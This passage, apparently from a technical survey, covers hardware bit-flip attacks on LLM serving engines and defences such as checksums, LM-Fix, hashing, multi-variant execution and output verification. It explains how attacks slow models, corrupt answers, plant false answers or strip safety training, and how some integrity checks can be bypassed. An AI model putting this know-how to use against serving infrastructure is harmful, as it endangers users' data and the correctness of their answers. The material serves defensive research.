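Each of these decisions relies on conditional branches, instructions that send the program to one of two places depending on a test. On x86 processors, the code for "jump if less than or equal" is 01111110, and the code for "jump if greater" is 01111111. If the last bit flips, the processor makes the opposite decision. The instruction is still valid, so the program can carry on without crashing.

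In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for branches where such a reversal would do serious harm. Most branches in a compiler only handle errors or bookkeeping. The researchers first read the source code of PyTorch 2.9.1 and narrowed about 139,000 lines to 35,000 that help choose a stored version or send work to the GPU. They then used an automated analysis to examine the 36,861 conditional branches in this code.

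For each branch, the analysis traced backward to find what the branch tests and forward to find what can happen on each side, such as reusing a stored version on one side and compiling a new one on the other. It discarded branches where the relevant side led only to a crash, and ranked the rest by how closely they matched decision points the researchers had identified by hand.

The researchers tested the 20 highest-ranked branches for each of two goals. Ten branches made the model at least twice as slow, and five made it write gibberish. Three random samples of 20 branches contained none that achieved either goal, so vulnerable branches are probably uncommon. But finding none in 60 branches is compatible with a rate of up to about 5 percent, or about 1,800 branches for each goal, which could be too many for developers to find and protect one by one.

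### Correct answers, a hundred times slower

JITterFlip then attacked four models on a machine with an RTX 3090 and DDR4 memory without ECC. The models ran on the GPU, but the attack hammered only the host's memory. The attacker first looks for a weak memory cell whose position in its page and flip direction match the branch bit, then uses an existing technique to make the operating system reload the page of program code onto that weak memory.

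One flip made each model about a hundred times slower without changing any output tokens. Each request in the table produced 32 tokens.

| Model | Normal time | Time after the flip | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 s | 105.9 s | 125 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.79 s | 76.5 s | 97 times |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.73 s | 77.9 s | 106 times |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.05 s | 107.3 s | 103 times |

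Flips of this kind affect which stored version the host chooses. The host then takes a much slower route to the same computation, perhaps because it rejects a version that fits. Flips in the code that sends work to the GPU instead turned the answers of all four models into gibberish.

The attacker doesn't need to know which model the server runs. In tests that used software to flip bits, five of the ten branches that caused slowdowns did so on all four models. However, the attacker does need to know the exact version of PyTorch, because an update can move or remove a vulnerable branch.

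A matching memory cell is also hard to find. The memory search on this machine recorded 137 flips. If no others were available, the chance that any of them would match one of the 15 vulnerable branches in position and direction would be about 3 percent. The researchers needed a match for each effect, so they presumably searched more memory or were very lucky.

They call the slowdown stealthy because the answers stay correct. Checks on the output would miss it, but an operator would quickly notice a one-second request taking a minute and a half. Finding the cause would be harder, since the weights and the GPU programs are intact. Restarting the engine might not help, because Linux keeps recently used program files in memory and could give the new process the same damaged page.

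Wang and colleagues ran PyTorch's compiler directly rather than through a serving engine. The same flips might have a different effect in vLLM, because it combines the compiler with its own caching. ECC would normally correct a single flip, but *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows Rowhammer attacks on DDR4 servers that had it.

### Checking each block number before use

Assignment validation defends directly against BlockJack. The engine keeps a second record, in the host's memory, of which blocks the scheduler gave to each request. Before reading or writing the cache, it compares the block table with this record and rejects any entry that differs. In the example above, the table would contain 7 and the record would still contain 5, so the engine would stop before reading Bob's text.

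Wang and colleagues, who developed BlockJack, reported the flaw to vLLM and SGLang on 15 September 2026 and to Sonar nine days later. vLLM confirmed it as a vulnerability within a week. vLLM and Sonar then each proposed a patch based on assignment validation. In the researchers' tests, both patches rejected every corrupted entry and let normal requests through. By early December, vLLM did not appear to have published an advisory for the flaw or a release containing the patch. Version 0.29.0 came out before the researchers reported the flaw.

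The researchers say that the check slows serving and could be optimised, but they give no measurements. For 256 requests of 2,048 tokens each, the table has 32,768 entries, or 128 kilobytes, which a processor can compare in microseconds. Most of the slowdown may come from coordination, because when the table is in GPU memory and the record is on the host, the GPU might have to wait for the comparison before each step. A second copy on the GPU would avoid the wait, but an attacker who can hammer GPU memory might be able to change both copies.

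A flip could also occur just after a check. If the engine checks the table once per step, the redirected read can influence at most one token before the next check catches it, which is much less useful to an attacker than influencing a whole answer. The attacker can still make requests fail by changing either the table or the record, so validation protects users' data better than it protects availability. Validation also can't detect when the scheduler has assigned the wrong block, because the table and the record would then contain the same mistake.

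### Checking program code

Code-integrity checks compare the program in memory with a known good version. They are suited to detecting JITterFlip because its targets are in program files that shouldn't change while the server is running. The engine can store a fingerprint of each page of code in advance and recompute it regularly. Rereading the file could fail, because the operating system might return the damaged copy from memory. Code compiled on the server needs its own fingerprint, taken when it is generated.

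Some existing defences check that a program jumps only to places its developers intended. They would not detect JITterFlip, because both destinations of a conditional branch are intended. Developers could repeat important tests, so that an attacker would have to reverse two branches. This would add little overhead for a few branches, but developers would first have to know which ones to protect.

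The check itself also ends in a branch, either "accept" or "reject", which an attacker could try to flip. JITterFlip points out that earlier Rowhammer research attacked cryptographic software this way. The same weakness could affect assignment validation. Running the check in a separate, better-protected place would make such an attack harder.

JITterFlip proposes these measures but doesn't test their effectiveness or overhead. It does test two defences designed for model weights. One, LM-Fix, found and repaired all four flipped weight bits in a small Qwen model, but a flipped branch still made the same model 184 times slower.

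Operators can take the simpler step of monitoring for slow requests and unexpected recompilation, and move traffic to another machine when an alarm goes off. This doesn't prevent the attack, but it can limit the slowdown to minutes. An alarm for slow requests wouldn't catch BlockJack, because a redirected request doesn't necessarily take longer than usual.

### Giving each tenant a separate engine

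If each tenant has a dedicated serving instance with its own pool of cache blocks, a wrong block number can't point to another tenant's text. At worst, it mixes up conversations within the same tenant. If that tenant is a hospital, confusing two patients' conversations could still be a serious breach, so the operator has to decide whether a tenant means an organisation or an individual user.

Separate instances give up the savings from sharing, and each normally needs its own copy of the weights. Twenty instances of an 8-billion-parameter model in BF16 would need about 320 gigabytes for weights alone. Assignment validation lets tenants keep sharing an engine, so it is the better choice for most public services if its overhead turns out to be small.

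Separate instances on the same machine don't necessarily stop JITterFlip. Linux can let several processes share one copy of a program file in memory, so one bit flip could slow all of them. A tenant who must be protected from this attack needs a separate machine, or at least one where no outsider can run programs on the CPU or the GPU. The CPU is included because both physical demonstrations flipped bits in the host's ordinary memory.

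## Checksums, range checks and repair

An engine can catch a wrong block number by comparing it with a second record. Most of its memory holds numbers such as weights and cached values, which need other checks, and the GPU can also make arithmetic errors. Engineers designed most of the available checks for accidental faults, so they may not stop an attacker who knows about them.

### Checking a matrix multiplication

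Most of an LLM's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), a method from 1984, checks each multiplication with a much smaller one. Suppose the GPU multiplies inputs X by weights W, where each inner pair of brackets is one row:

X = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], W = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], Y = XW = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The columns of X add up to [4, 6]. Multiplying these sums by W gives [62, 72], which must equal the column sums of Y. If a fault turns the 22 into 30, the second column of Y adds up to 80 and the check fails.

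The row check works the same way. The row sums of W are [11, 15], and multiplying X by them gives [41, 93], the correct row sums of Y. With the error, the first row adds up to 49 instead of 41. The two checks together place the error in the first row and second column, and subtracting 8 from that entry corrects it.

The column check doesn't detect a weight that was already wrong in memory. Suppose Rowhammer has changed the stored 6 to 14, a single bit flip in an 8-bit integer. Y becomes [[19, 30], [43, 74]], and its second column adds up to 104. The check passes because the GPU multiplied correctly and the prediction, 4 × 14 + 6 × 8 = 104, uses the same corrupted weight.

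Row sums of W saved before the flip do expose it. They still give expected sums of [41, 93], but the rows of Y now add up to [49, 117]. The engine therefore has to compute the row sums of W from a trusted copy of the model and keep them where the attacker can't change them.

An attacker who knows about the saved sums can look for bit flips that cancel out. Two flips could turn W's second row from [7, 8] into [15, 0], which still adds up to 15, so every row check would pass. The engine could prevent this by multiplying each column of W by a secret random number before adding up each row, so the attacker wouldn't know which changes cancel.

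### Rounding errors and thresholds

With BF16 numbers, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so the check needs a threshold. According to Khosla's *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), the usual formula sets it at K × u, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative rounding error. The formula is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, the result is about 0.0005 with 32-bit numbers but about 32 with BF16, so the formula gives no usable threshold for BF16.

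Khosla instead measured the rounding differences in 20,000 fault-free BF16 multiplications of random matrices on an NVIDIA T4, and extrapolated a threshold that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. Khosla then flipped bits in the results. The check detected 76 percent of single-bit flips in the exponent, short of the 90 percent target Khosla had set in advance. It detected none of the 600 cases with flips in the three lowest mantissa bits.

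A model with 32 blocks of seven weight matrices each does 224 matrix multiplications per decoding step. At 20 steps a second, Khosla's threshold would cause a false alarm about every four minutes. The engine could repeat the multiplication, but the same GPU may round the same way, and the result would then fail the check again.

Khosla's analysis code also understated the detection rate by up to 14 percentage points. It counted an error as detected only if the difference exceeded the threshold, and this comparison was false for some results that were no longer finite numbers. An engine with the same bug would ignore some of the largest errors.

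Results from faulty hardware are less encouraging. Khosla cites a 2025 study in which Ma and others tested checksums with 32-bit numbers on 15 production machines known to produce silent errors. The checksums missed the errors on 14 of the machines, apparently because the errors were small compared with the matrices.

Tighter thresholds may help. *V-ABFT* (2026) bases them on the variance of the numbers being multiplied and reports an average slowdown of 12 percent on Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

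### What accidental faults do

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, simulated random faults by flipping bits in an A100's registers while it ran six small models, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters. A single flip disrupted 21.7 percent of runs on average, mostly by crashing them. Eight flips in one run raised this to 85.6 percent, but that many accidental flips at once would be very unusual.

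Silent data corruption was much rarer. In a separate set of 18,000 runs with one bit flip each, 200 runs, or 1.1 percent, finished with a changed token and no error message. Wrong numbers caused 89 percent of these cases, and wrong memory addresses caused the rest. Flips in the top exponent bit were by far the most dangerous, and one turned about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37. The output layer, which scores every possible next token, was the most vulnerable part of the model.

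Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested three larger models on 13 tasks. They used software to flip one bit per request in either an intermediate result or a weight. Accuracy averaged over the three models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.0 points on mathematics and programming. The SBFA attack, by contrast, reduced accuracy to zero with one carefully chosen flip.

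Errors did the most harm while the model was producing its first token and in the last three or four blocks, where little computation remained to dampen them. Within a block, the most sensitive part was the down projection, the matrix that shrinks a wide intermediate vector back to normal size. Huang and colleagues think this shrinking concentrates the error. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, also found this matrix sensitive but attribute this to the normalisation step after it, in which one huge value changes the scale of all the others, and both explanations could be right.

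Flips in cached keys and values lowered accuracy by less than one point on average, but the effect differed greatly between layers. Phi scored 82.5 percent with a flip in the cache of layer 8 and 73.3 percent with one in layer 9.

Both studies measured what happens after a flip, so they don't show how often flips occur by accident.

### Ignoring harmless errors

If most errors are harmless, repeating a multiplication after every one of them wastes energy. Xie and colleagues designed ReaLM for accelerators that save power by running at low voltage, which causes more arithmetic errors. ReaLM uses checksums to estimate the size and number of errors, and repeats the multiplication only when the two together are likely to harm the answer. The multiplication takes 8-bit integers and produces 32-bit integers, so rounding doesn't affect the checksums.

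In simulation, ReaLM used up to 35.83 percent less energy than earlier methods. Its extra circuits added 1.42 percent to area and 1.79 percent to power. The savings came mostly from robust parts of the model and were only about 3 percent for the down projection. Xie and colleagues assumed that the chip reads correct data from memory, so ReaLM isn't designed to detect a Rowhammer flip in a weight.

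Its rule for robust parts ignores a small number of errors, however large they are. This is reasonable for random errors but would also be risky against an attacker, because CacheTrap can force a particular answer by enlarging just one number in the right place.

Huang and colleagues save computation by applying checksums only to the most vulnerable matrices. These account for about 31 percent of the matrix arithmetic, and protecting them prevented 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy loss. The overhead in practice is uncertain because they estimated it from the amount of arithmetic, while LLM serving is often limited by memory speed. An attacker could still target a matrix without a checksum.

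They also tried generating the first token twice and comparing the results. This caught 82 percent of the harmful arithmetic faults and delayed the first token by 3.4 percent. This check can't catch a corrupted weight that affects both attempts in the same way, which is one reason to compare differently built variants instead.

### Range checks

A range check stops or clips values that are far outside what a layer normally produces. It adds very little overhead and would catch a jump from 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37. But LLMs naturally produce a few very large values, so the limits have to be wide.

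*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) studies a limit that follows from the inputs. An entry of Y can't be larger than the length of its row of X times the length of its column of W. The 22 in the earlier example comes from [1, 2], with length √5, and [6, 8], with length 10, so its limit is about 22.4. Checking this limit would catch a fault that changes the 22 to 30 but miss one that changes it to 5.

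The limit is much looser for realistic sizes. The product of two unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers is typically about one sixty-fourth of the limit, so an error could make it many times larger without being detected. The paper proposes this check as an alternative to ABFT that needs less computation. For mixture-of-experts models, it still recommends checksums for the router, which chooses the parts of the model that process each token.

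Attackers can avoid range checks fairly easily. SBFA only makes changes that keep a weight within its layer's normal range. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes an attack that flips sign bits, which leaves each weight's size unchanged, and reports that it fully or largely bypassed the defences tested. *BitHydra* (2025) uses bit flips to make models write extremely long answers. Clipping weights barely affected the attack on two of the three models, where at least 98 percent of answers still reached the maximum length. On the third, that share fell from 99 to 79 percent.

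Storing numbers as 8-bit integers also limits how large an error can be. When Huang and colleagues did this for the down projections in Phi, accuracy on science questions rose from 81.8 to 83.0 percent with a fault but fell from 85.2 to 84.4 percent without one. The change would therefore lower overall accuracy on a server where faults are rare.

### LM-Fix

An engine can also test the whole model by running a fixed piece of text through it and comparing the result with one saved earlier. In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) compare the numbers in the final layer before the model picks a token, so they can detect a bit flip that wouldn't change the chosen token. They injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten models. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B when the test runs after every answer.

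| Length of test text | Flips detected | Added time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 token | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 tokens | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 200 tokens | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 98.1% | 17.0% |

With 200 tokens, detection ranged from 91.1 to 99.8 percent across the ten models, and the added time ranged from 1.0 to 7.7 percent. LM-Fix also detected every tested case of two attacks that flip 5 to 25 bits to remove a model's safety training.

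The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits of a weight. Tahmasivand and colleagues call them safe because they had no meaningful effect on perplexity. That is reasonable for random flips, but an attacker can look for flips that do harm without affecting the test. *BitFlipScope* points out that a single fixed text may leave some weights unused. For example, the test reads only the embedding table rows for tokens in its text, so it can't detect a flip in any other row. Changing the text regularly and keeping it secret would make it harder for an attacker to find flips that the test misses.

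The comparison also requires the calculation to round identically every time. Tahmasivand and colleagues say the test can run alongside users' requests, but changes in the batch can alter rounding, which might cause false alarms.

### Finding and repairing the damage

After an alarm, LM-Fix compares each layer's output with a saved one to find the damaged layer. It then locates the affected rows and columns of the weight matrix and recovers the original values from saved sums. In the earlier example, after finding that the 14 is wrong, the engine subtracts the remaining 5 from the saved row sum of 11 to get the original weight, 6. LM-Fix reads the weights' bits as integers for this step, so the repair is exact. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer, and it was more than 100 times faster than reloading the model. The saved data takes up 1.9 to 5 percent as much memory as the model.

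*BitFlipScope* starts from a model already known to be faulty. If a clean copy is available, it runs both models on the same text and looks for the first block where their internal values clearly diverge. It then hashes the weight matrices in the suspect part and compares individual weights only where the hashes differ. Replacing the damaged matrix restored the original accuracy in every test.

When no clean copy of the model is available, *BitFlipScope* slightly strengthens and weakens each block's contribution and measures the model's loss on test questions. If a block is damaged, weakening it reduces the loss and strengthening it increases the loss sharply. The method found the damaged block in all eight single-flip tests on two Llama models. Switching that block off raised the smaller model's accuracy from 3.2 to 51 percent, compared with 61 percent before the fault. The larger model's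 accuracy rose from 3.9 to 56 percent, compared with 69 percent before the fault.

The search needs between 64 and 256 passes over a set of test questions, but *BitFlipScope* doesn't report how many seconds a repair takes. The search probably works best on flips that ruin the model, which operators would notice anyway. A flip that plants one false answer might hardly change the loss on general questions.

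Neither repair method removes the weak memory cell, so if the engine writes the correct weight back to the same place, an attacker can flip the same bit again.

### Hashing weights and cached blocks

A cryptographic hash needs no threshold because any change to the data changes the hash. It works well for weights, which should stay the same from loading until shutdown. Hashing all the weights requires reading them all from memory, as a decoding step does. A check once a minute would therefore add about one decoding step's time per minute for reading, plus the time to compute the hash.

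A hash can detect a changed weight but can't restore it. *Crossfire* (2025), a defence for graph neural networks, combines hashes with a repair method. It restored over 99 percent of prediction quality after up to 55 bit flips, but the tests didn't include LLMs.

Yamamoto and Matsuura built the cached-text check that vLLM's maintainers declined to adopt. The engine computes a SHA-256 hash of each full cache block, stores it in host memory and checks it whenever a new request reuses the block. If the hashes differ, the engine discards the block and recomputes it. The check caught all 120 injected flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 normal requests. It had no measurable effect on speed, but the test machine handled one request at a time and its CPU and GPU share one memory.

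An ordinary GPU server would have to copy every checked block to the host. Each block of Qwen3-8B holds 2.25 megabytes, so a 2,000-token system prompt takes up about 280 megabytes. At 50 requests a second, the check would move roughly 14 gigabytes per second. Computing the hashes on the GPU would avoid this copying, and Yamamoto and Matsuura suggest it as an improvement.

Discarding only the damaged block may not be enough. Yamamoto and Matsuura note in their follow-up that new requests compute the cache for their own text from the corrupted prefix. The engine would hash these later blocks after the damage had spread to them, so their hashes would match. It should therefore also discard every block it computed from the damaged one.

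The same follow-up argues for checking the cache instead of the answers, because harmful answers look like a model's ordinary mistakes. The hash check would not stop CacheTrap, because that attack changes a request's own cache while the model is still processing the prompt. It would also not stop BlockJack, for which the defense is assignment validation.

### Check bits with a secret key

Error-correcting codes fail when too many bit flips land in one group of bits, as in GPUThor's attack. An attacker who knows which bits form a group can target them. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret key to scatter each group across a layer's weights, so that flips in neighbouring weights usually land in different groups. It hides the check bits in the lowest bits of less important layers, so it needs no extra memory.

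In language-model tests of SANAI, each group protects the top four bits of 12 weights and can correct 12 errors. An attack on Llama 3 8B cut its MMLU score from 70 to 37 percent, and SANAI restored it to 70 percent. A simulated attacker who knew the code needed 23 times as many bit flips to do the same damage as on an unprotected model.

These results assume that errors hit only the protected layers and not the layers that hold the check bits, but an attacker would have no reason to limit the attack this way. The language-model tests also left out the embedding table and the output layer. The TFL attack planted its false answers in the output layer, so the tested version of SANAI would not have stopped it.

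### Attacks between checks

Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that operators can run LM-Fix every few minutes because Rowhammer is slow. They cite about 30 hours to find one useful flip in a GPU memory bank. An attacker spends most of that time searching for weak cells and can finish the search before touching the model. The final steps of GPUThor and CacheTrap were far quicker.

If a server answers 20 requests a second and checks its weights every five minutes, a bit flip just after a check can affect 6,000 answers. Checking at random times would stop the attacker from choosing the best moment, but many users could still get wrong answers.

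LM-Fix can also hold back each answer until the test has passed. This works well against flipped weights, because they normally stay wrong until someone repairs them. It doesn't suit services that stream text, because users would have read most of the answer before the test ran.

Frequent checks also let the attacker disrupt the service. Each detected bit flip makes the engine repair weights or recompute cached text, and a flip in a saved checksum can have the same effect even if the model is intact. After repeated alarms in a memory area, the engine should stop using it and alert the operator, who can look for the program causing the flips.

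## Running different implementations and comparing results

Checksums and test prompts can catch many wrong numbers, but they usually run inside the engine they check, so one software flaw can affect both. An operator can instead send each request to two or more programs that do the same job in different ways, and compare the results. An attack usually depends on details of one program, such as where it stores a value or which library it calls. It will probably fail on the other programs or crash them, so the results will no longer match. Security engineers call this method multi-variant execution and each program a variant.

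### What two variants detect and three can outvote

Cox, Evans and colleagues set out the method in *N-Variant Systems* (2006). Their system runs variants of a program that act alike on normal input but differ in one respect that a certain kind of attack depends on. It copies every input to all the variants, and a monitor compares their behaviour before any output leaves the machine.

In one design, the first variant uses only memory addresses that start with a 0 bit, and the second uses only addresses that start with a 1. If an attacker exploits a bug to overwrite data at a fixed address, that address is valid in only one variant, so the other crashes and the monitor restarts both from a clean state. This is guaranteed even if the attacker knows exactly how both variants work, but only for attacks that supply a complete address. An attack that overwrites whatever lies 100 bytes after a known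 object could work on both variants.

If two variants disagree, the monitor can detect the fault but cannot identify which variant is right. It can stop or retry, so an attacker who keeps causing disagreements can still interrupt the service. With three variants, the monitor can accept the result that two of them share and keep going. In general, outvoting f wrong variants takes 2f + 1 variants in total and a trusted monitor. Without such a monitor, the variants have to reach agreement themselves, even though some may send false messages, and *PatchyBFT* (2026) gives 3f + 1 as the number that standard methods need.

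Voting works only if the variants fail separately. Suppose each of three variants gives a wrong answer with probability p, independently of the others. At least two are wrong together with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

which is about three in a million if p is one in 1,000. If the variants also share a flaw that affects one request in 10,000, the vote goes wrong more than 30 times as often. An attacker who knows the shared flaw can trigger it every time. All three variants then agree on the wrong result, and the monitor notices nothing. Even if only two of them have the flaw, they can outvote the correct one.

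Cox and colleagues cite experiments in which separately written versions of a program shared flaws. LLM engines have also copied code from one another, which is how a vulnerable file got from vLLM into SGLang. Writing independent versions is expensive, so *PatchyBFT* has several LLMs write them. These versions might still contain the same mistakes, and *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a way to measure how often they do.

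### MVTEE

*MVTEE* (Qin and Gu, Middleware 2025) runs different implementations of a neural network and compares their results. It aims to catch software flaws, such as memory errors in a machine-learning library, and faults, such as bit flips.

Before deployment, MVTEE cuts the model into partitions. It starts with every operation in its own partition, then repeatedly picks a random connection and merges the two partitions it joins, until the chosen number remains. The random choice favours merges that keep the partitions similar in size. Each cut becomes a checkpoint where the monitor can compare intermediate results. Smaller partitions give an attack less time before the next check, but they add comparisons and stop the compiler from optimising across the cuts.

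MVTEE then creates variants of each partition at several levels:

- Graph: it adds operations that change nothing, splits or combines operations, or reorders channels and adjusts the next layer to match.
- Runtime: it runs the partition in different software, such as ONNX Runtime, PyTorch or TensorFlow.
- Compiler: it generates different machine code or adds checks for memory errors.
- Hardware: it uses different processors or different kinds of trusted execution environment (TEE).

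The monitor and each variant run in separate TEEs, so a compromised variant can't easily tamper with the monitor. At each checkpoint, the monitor checks whether the variants' outputs are similar enough, with thresholds that allow for normal rounding. By default, all variants must agree. In asynchronous mode, the monitor passes on a result as soon as a majority agrees, checks the slower variant's result when it arrives, and reacts at the next checkpoint if that result differs. Asynchronous mode raised throughput by 3 to 34 percent. Operators can also save resources by running several variants only for the partitions they consider most vulnerable, but the monitor can't compare results for a partition with only one variant.

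Qin and Gu tested seven image-recognition networks on Intel CPUs. They tested no LLMs and used no GPUs. The table compares MVTEE with the original, unpartitioned models. With pipelining, different partitions work on different inputs at the same time.

| Partitions with three variants | Latency, one input at a time | Throughput with pipelining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of five | 19 to 129% higher | 82 to 209% higher |
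| Three of five | 64 to 176% higher | from 14% lower to 11% higher |

The pipelined results overstate MVTEE's performance because the original models had no pipelining. Pipelining without any comparison of results raised throughput by 173 to 542 percent, so the comparisons removed much of that gain. When each of the five partitions had three variants, latency more than tripled for most models processing one input at a time.

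Qin and Gu evaluated security by analysis and ran no live attacks. They went through past vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and listed variants that should resist each kind. They also argued that FrameFlip, an attack that flips a bit in the mathematics library OpenBLAS, would not affect a variant that uses a different library. The argument is convincing for flaws in a single library, but the analysis doesn't show how often the monitor would catch a real attack or raise a false alarm.

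Adapting MVTEE to LLMs would take considerable work. Its variants keep no data between inputs, but an LLM engine relies on its KV cache. The engine also runs the model once per token, so each token would have to pass every checkpoint. Three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model in BF16 would take up 48 gigabytes of memory instead of 16.

### Why correct engines write different answers

Comparing LLM engines is difficult because two correct ones often give different answers. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, the BF16 format can store only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 twice leaves 256, because 257 rounds back to 256 each time, but adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. GPUs usually add in a more precise format, which makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them. Gond, Kamath and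 colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that GPU programs vary the order of additions to suit the batch size. Other users' traffic can therefore change how a request's numbers round.

A rounding difference changes the chosen token only when two candidates are nearly tied. But the model bases each token on all earlier ones, so once one token changes, the rest of the answer usually changes too. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests alone and again alongside other traffic. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most diverged again almost immediately after it.

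In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines, using Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. They used the same weights and GPU, ran one request at a time and always chose the most likely token. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored about 78 percent with the reference, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. It scored 73.5 percent with LMDeploy and 61.9 percent with Ollama, a gap of up to 16.6 points.

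The largest gaps came mainly from hidden default settings. Ollama penalises repeated tokens by default, and turning this off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points. Ollama and LMDeploy also added an extra token at the start of the prompt. An operator can correct such settings, but rounding differences remain. For example, turning off prefix caching raised the same model's score on GPQA, a science test, by 3.5 points (seven of 198 questions) in Ollama but lowered it by half a point in llama.cpp.

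Pape and colleagues found that engines often disagreed on many more questions than the difference in their scores would suggest. A monitor that compared finished texts from different engines would raise constant false alarms, and in a vote among three engines, all three texts might differ.

### Comparing probabilities for the same text

An operator can avoid this problem by comparing probabilities instead of texts. The first engine generates the answer and records each token's probability. The second engine then calculates its own probability for each token in that answer, without generating a new one. Both engines have the same preceding text at every position, so a near tie at one position can't affect the next. If the first engine recorded 41 percent for a token and the second calculates 40, rounding is enough to explain the difference. If the second calculates 0.1 percent, something is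 probably wrong.

Comparing the two engines still requires a tolerance, but it can be fairly small. Pape and colleagues found that, before the texts diverged, most engines' probabilities for the most likely token were typically within about 1 percent of the reference engine's. The differences were larger for reasoning models, so operators would have to set the tolerance separately for each model and pair of engines.

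This comparison takes less compute than generating the answer twice because the second engine can process the whole text at once, as in prefill. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that prefill often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as decode. Checking every answer would therefore take roughly a fifth to a third of the GPU time needed to generate it, plus memory for a second copy of the model.

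Checking answers with a second, different engine should catch several attacks on shared engines. If BlockJack redirects a patient's request to another user's text, a second engine with its own block table would still receive the patient's real question and would probably score the altered answer as unlikely. It should also score a planted false answer as unlikely if its own weights are intact. Apparently nobody has tested this defence against either attack. The service would also have to hold back text until the check finishes, because the check can't undo an answer the user has already read.

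### Diagnosing silent bugs with Ekka

Developers use a similar comparison to find bugs that make an engine give worse answers without reporting an error. One such bug in vLLM lowered Gemma 3's accuracy on one test by nearly 30 percent. Gemma 3 should attend only to nearby tokens in five of every six layers, but vLLM applied this restriction to every layer. The developers took three months to find the cause.

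*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search with an LLM agent that compares a faulty engine with a trusted one. The agent first works out which components correspond, since one engine may combine three steps that the other keeps separate. It then writes code to convert their intermediate values to the same form.

Ekka runs the trusted engine at both low and full precision and uses the gap between the two as a measure of normal rounding error. A fixed tolerance would not work because rounding errors build up from layer to layer. Ekka then divides the faulty engine's error by the gap. This ratio stayed well below 1.5 for correct components and ranged from 3.1 to 1,093 for those with bugs. Because an error also affects later components, Ekka looks for the earliest component where the ratio rises and stays high.

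In tests on 17 real bugs in vLLM and SGLang, Ekka named three suspected components per attempt. A single attempt succeeded 80 percent of the time, and diagnosis cost less than 30 dollars per bug. Within a month, Ekka also diagnosed four new bugs that developers confirmed. Operators could use such a tool after two engines disagree, but it needs an example prompt that triggers the problem. An attacker's bit flip might be gone by the time they run it, or might affect only one server.

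### Deterministic inference

An engine can also remove the rounding differences by always adding numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. vLLM and SGLang both offer this, but it prevents the GPU from using its fastest methods. In tests by Gond and colleagues with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SGLang's deterministic mode lowered throughput by 24 to 36 percent. This mode also slows the whole batch, so when only one of eleven requests needed determinism, throughput still fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

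The alternative, LLM-42, generated 911 tokens per second in the same situation. It writes tokens in the normal, fast way, then replays them in groups of a fixed size so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the replay gives a different token, LLM-42 keeps the text before it, uses the replay's token and discards the rest of the group. It also replaces the cached keys and values with those from the replay. Users see only tokens that pass this check.

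Replaying tokens in large groups takes less computation per token, but each mismatch wastes more work. LLM-42 recomputed about 7 percent of tokens with groups of 32, compared with 46 percent with groups of 256. It therefore replays small groups from several requests together. Even when every request needed determinism, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight tests.

If inference is deterministic, an operator can run two identical servers and treat any difference in their tokens as a fault. This is a sensitive test for a bit flip on one server, but the two servers share every software flaw. Engines that differ enough to protect against software attacks will round differently, so comparing their outputs requires a tolerance. LLM-42's replay can't replace a second server because it uses the same weights as the first pass and would repeat the effect of a flipped bit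 in them.

### Checking workers that nobody trusts

Sometimes the party that wants to check an answer doesn't control the machine that produced it. The provider could secretly use a smaller model, store the weights less precisely or change the prompt, or it could introduce an error by accident. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

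*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks the numbers that the model produces just before it chooses a token. For every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 largest of these numbers, because rounding affects large numbers less. The provider stores them and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The checker runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the results.

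A record fails if more than 38 of the 128 numbers have the wrong exponent, or if the remaining digits differ too much. Honest runs had at most 28 wrong exponents across different GPUs and attention implementations. Changing the prompt produced at least 67 wrong exponents, and changing the model produced at least 125. Ong and colleagues report no errors in these tests, but they chose the thresholds after looking at some of the same data. They also warn that the method may not reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic on mixed hardware.

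TOPLOC doesn't check which model generated the text. A provider could generate the answer with a cheap model, then run that answer once through the promised model to produce a valid record.

DiFR closes this gap by also checking how the engine picked each token. Many engines add a random number to each candidate's score and choose the highest total. If the provider and the checker start from the same random seed, they add the same random numbers. For each token, DiFR calculates

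δ = (s_v + T × g_v) − (s_c + T × g_c)

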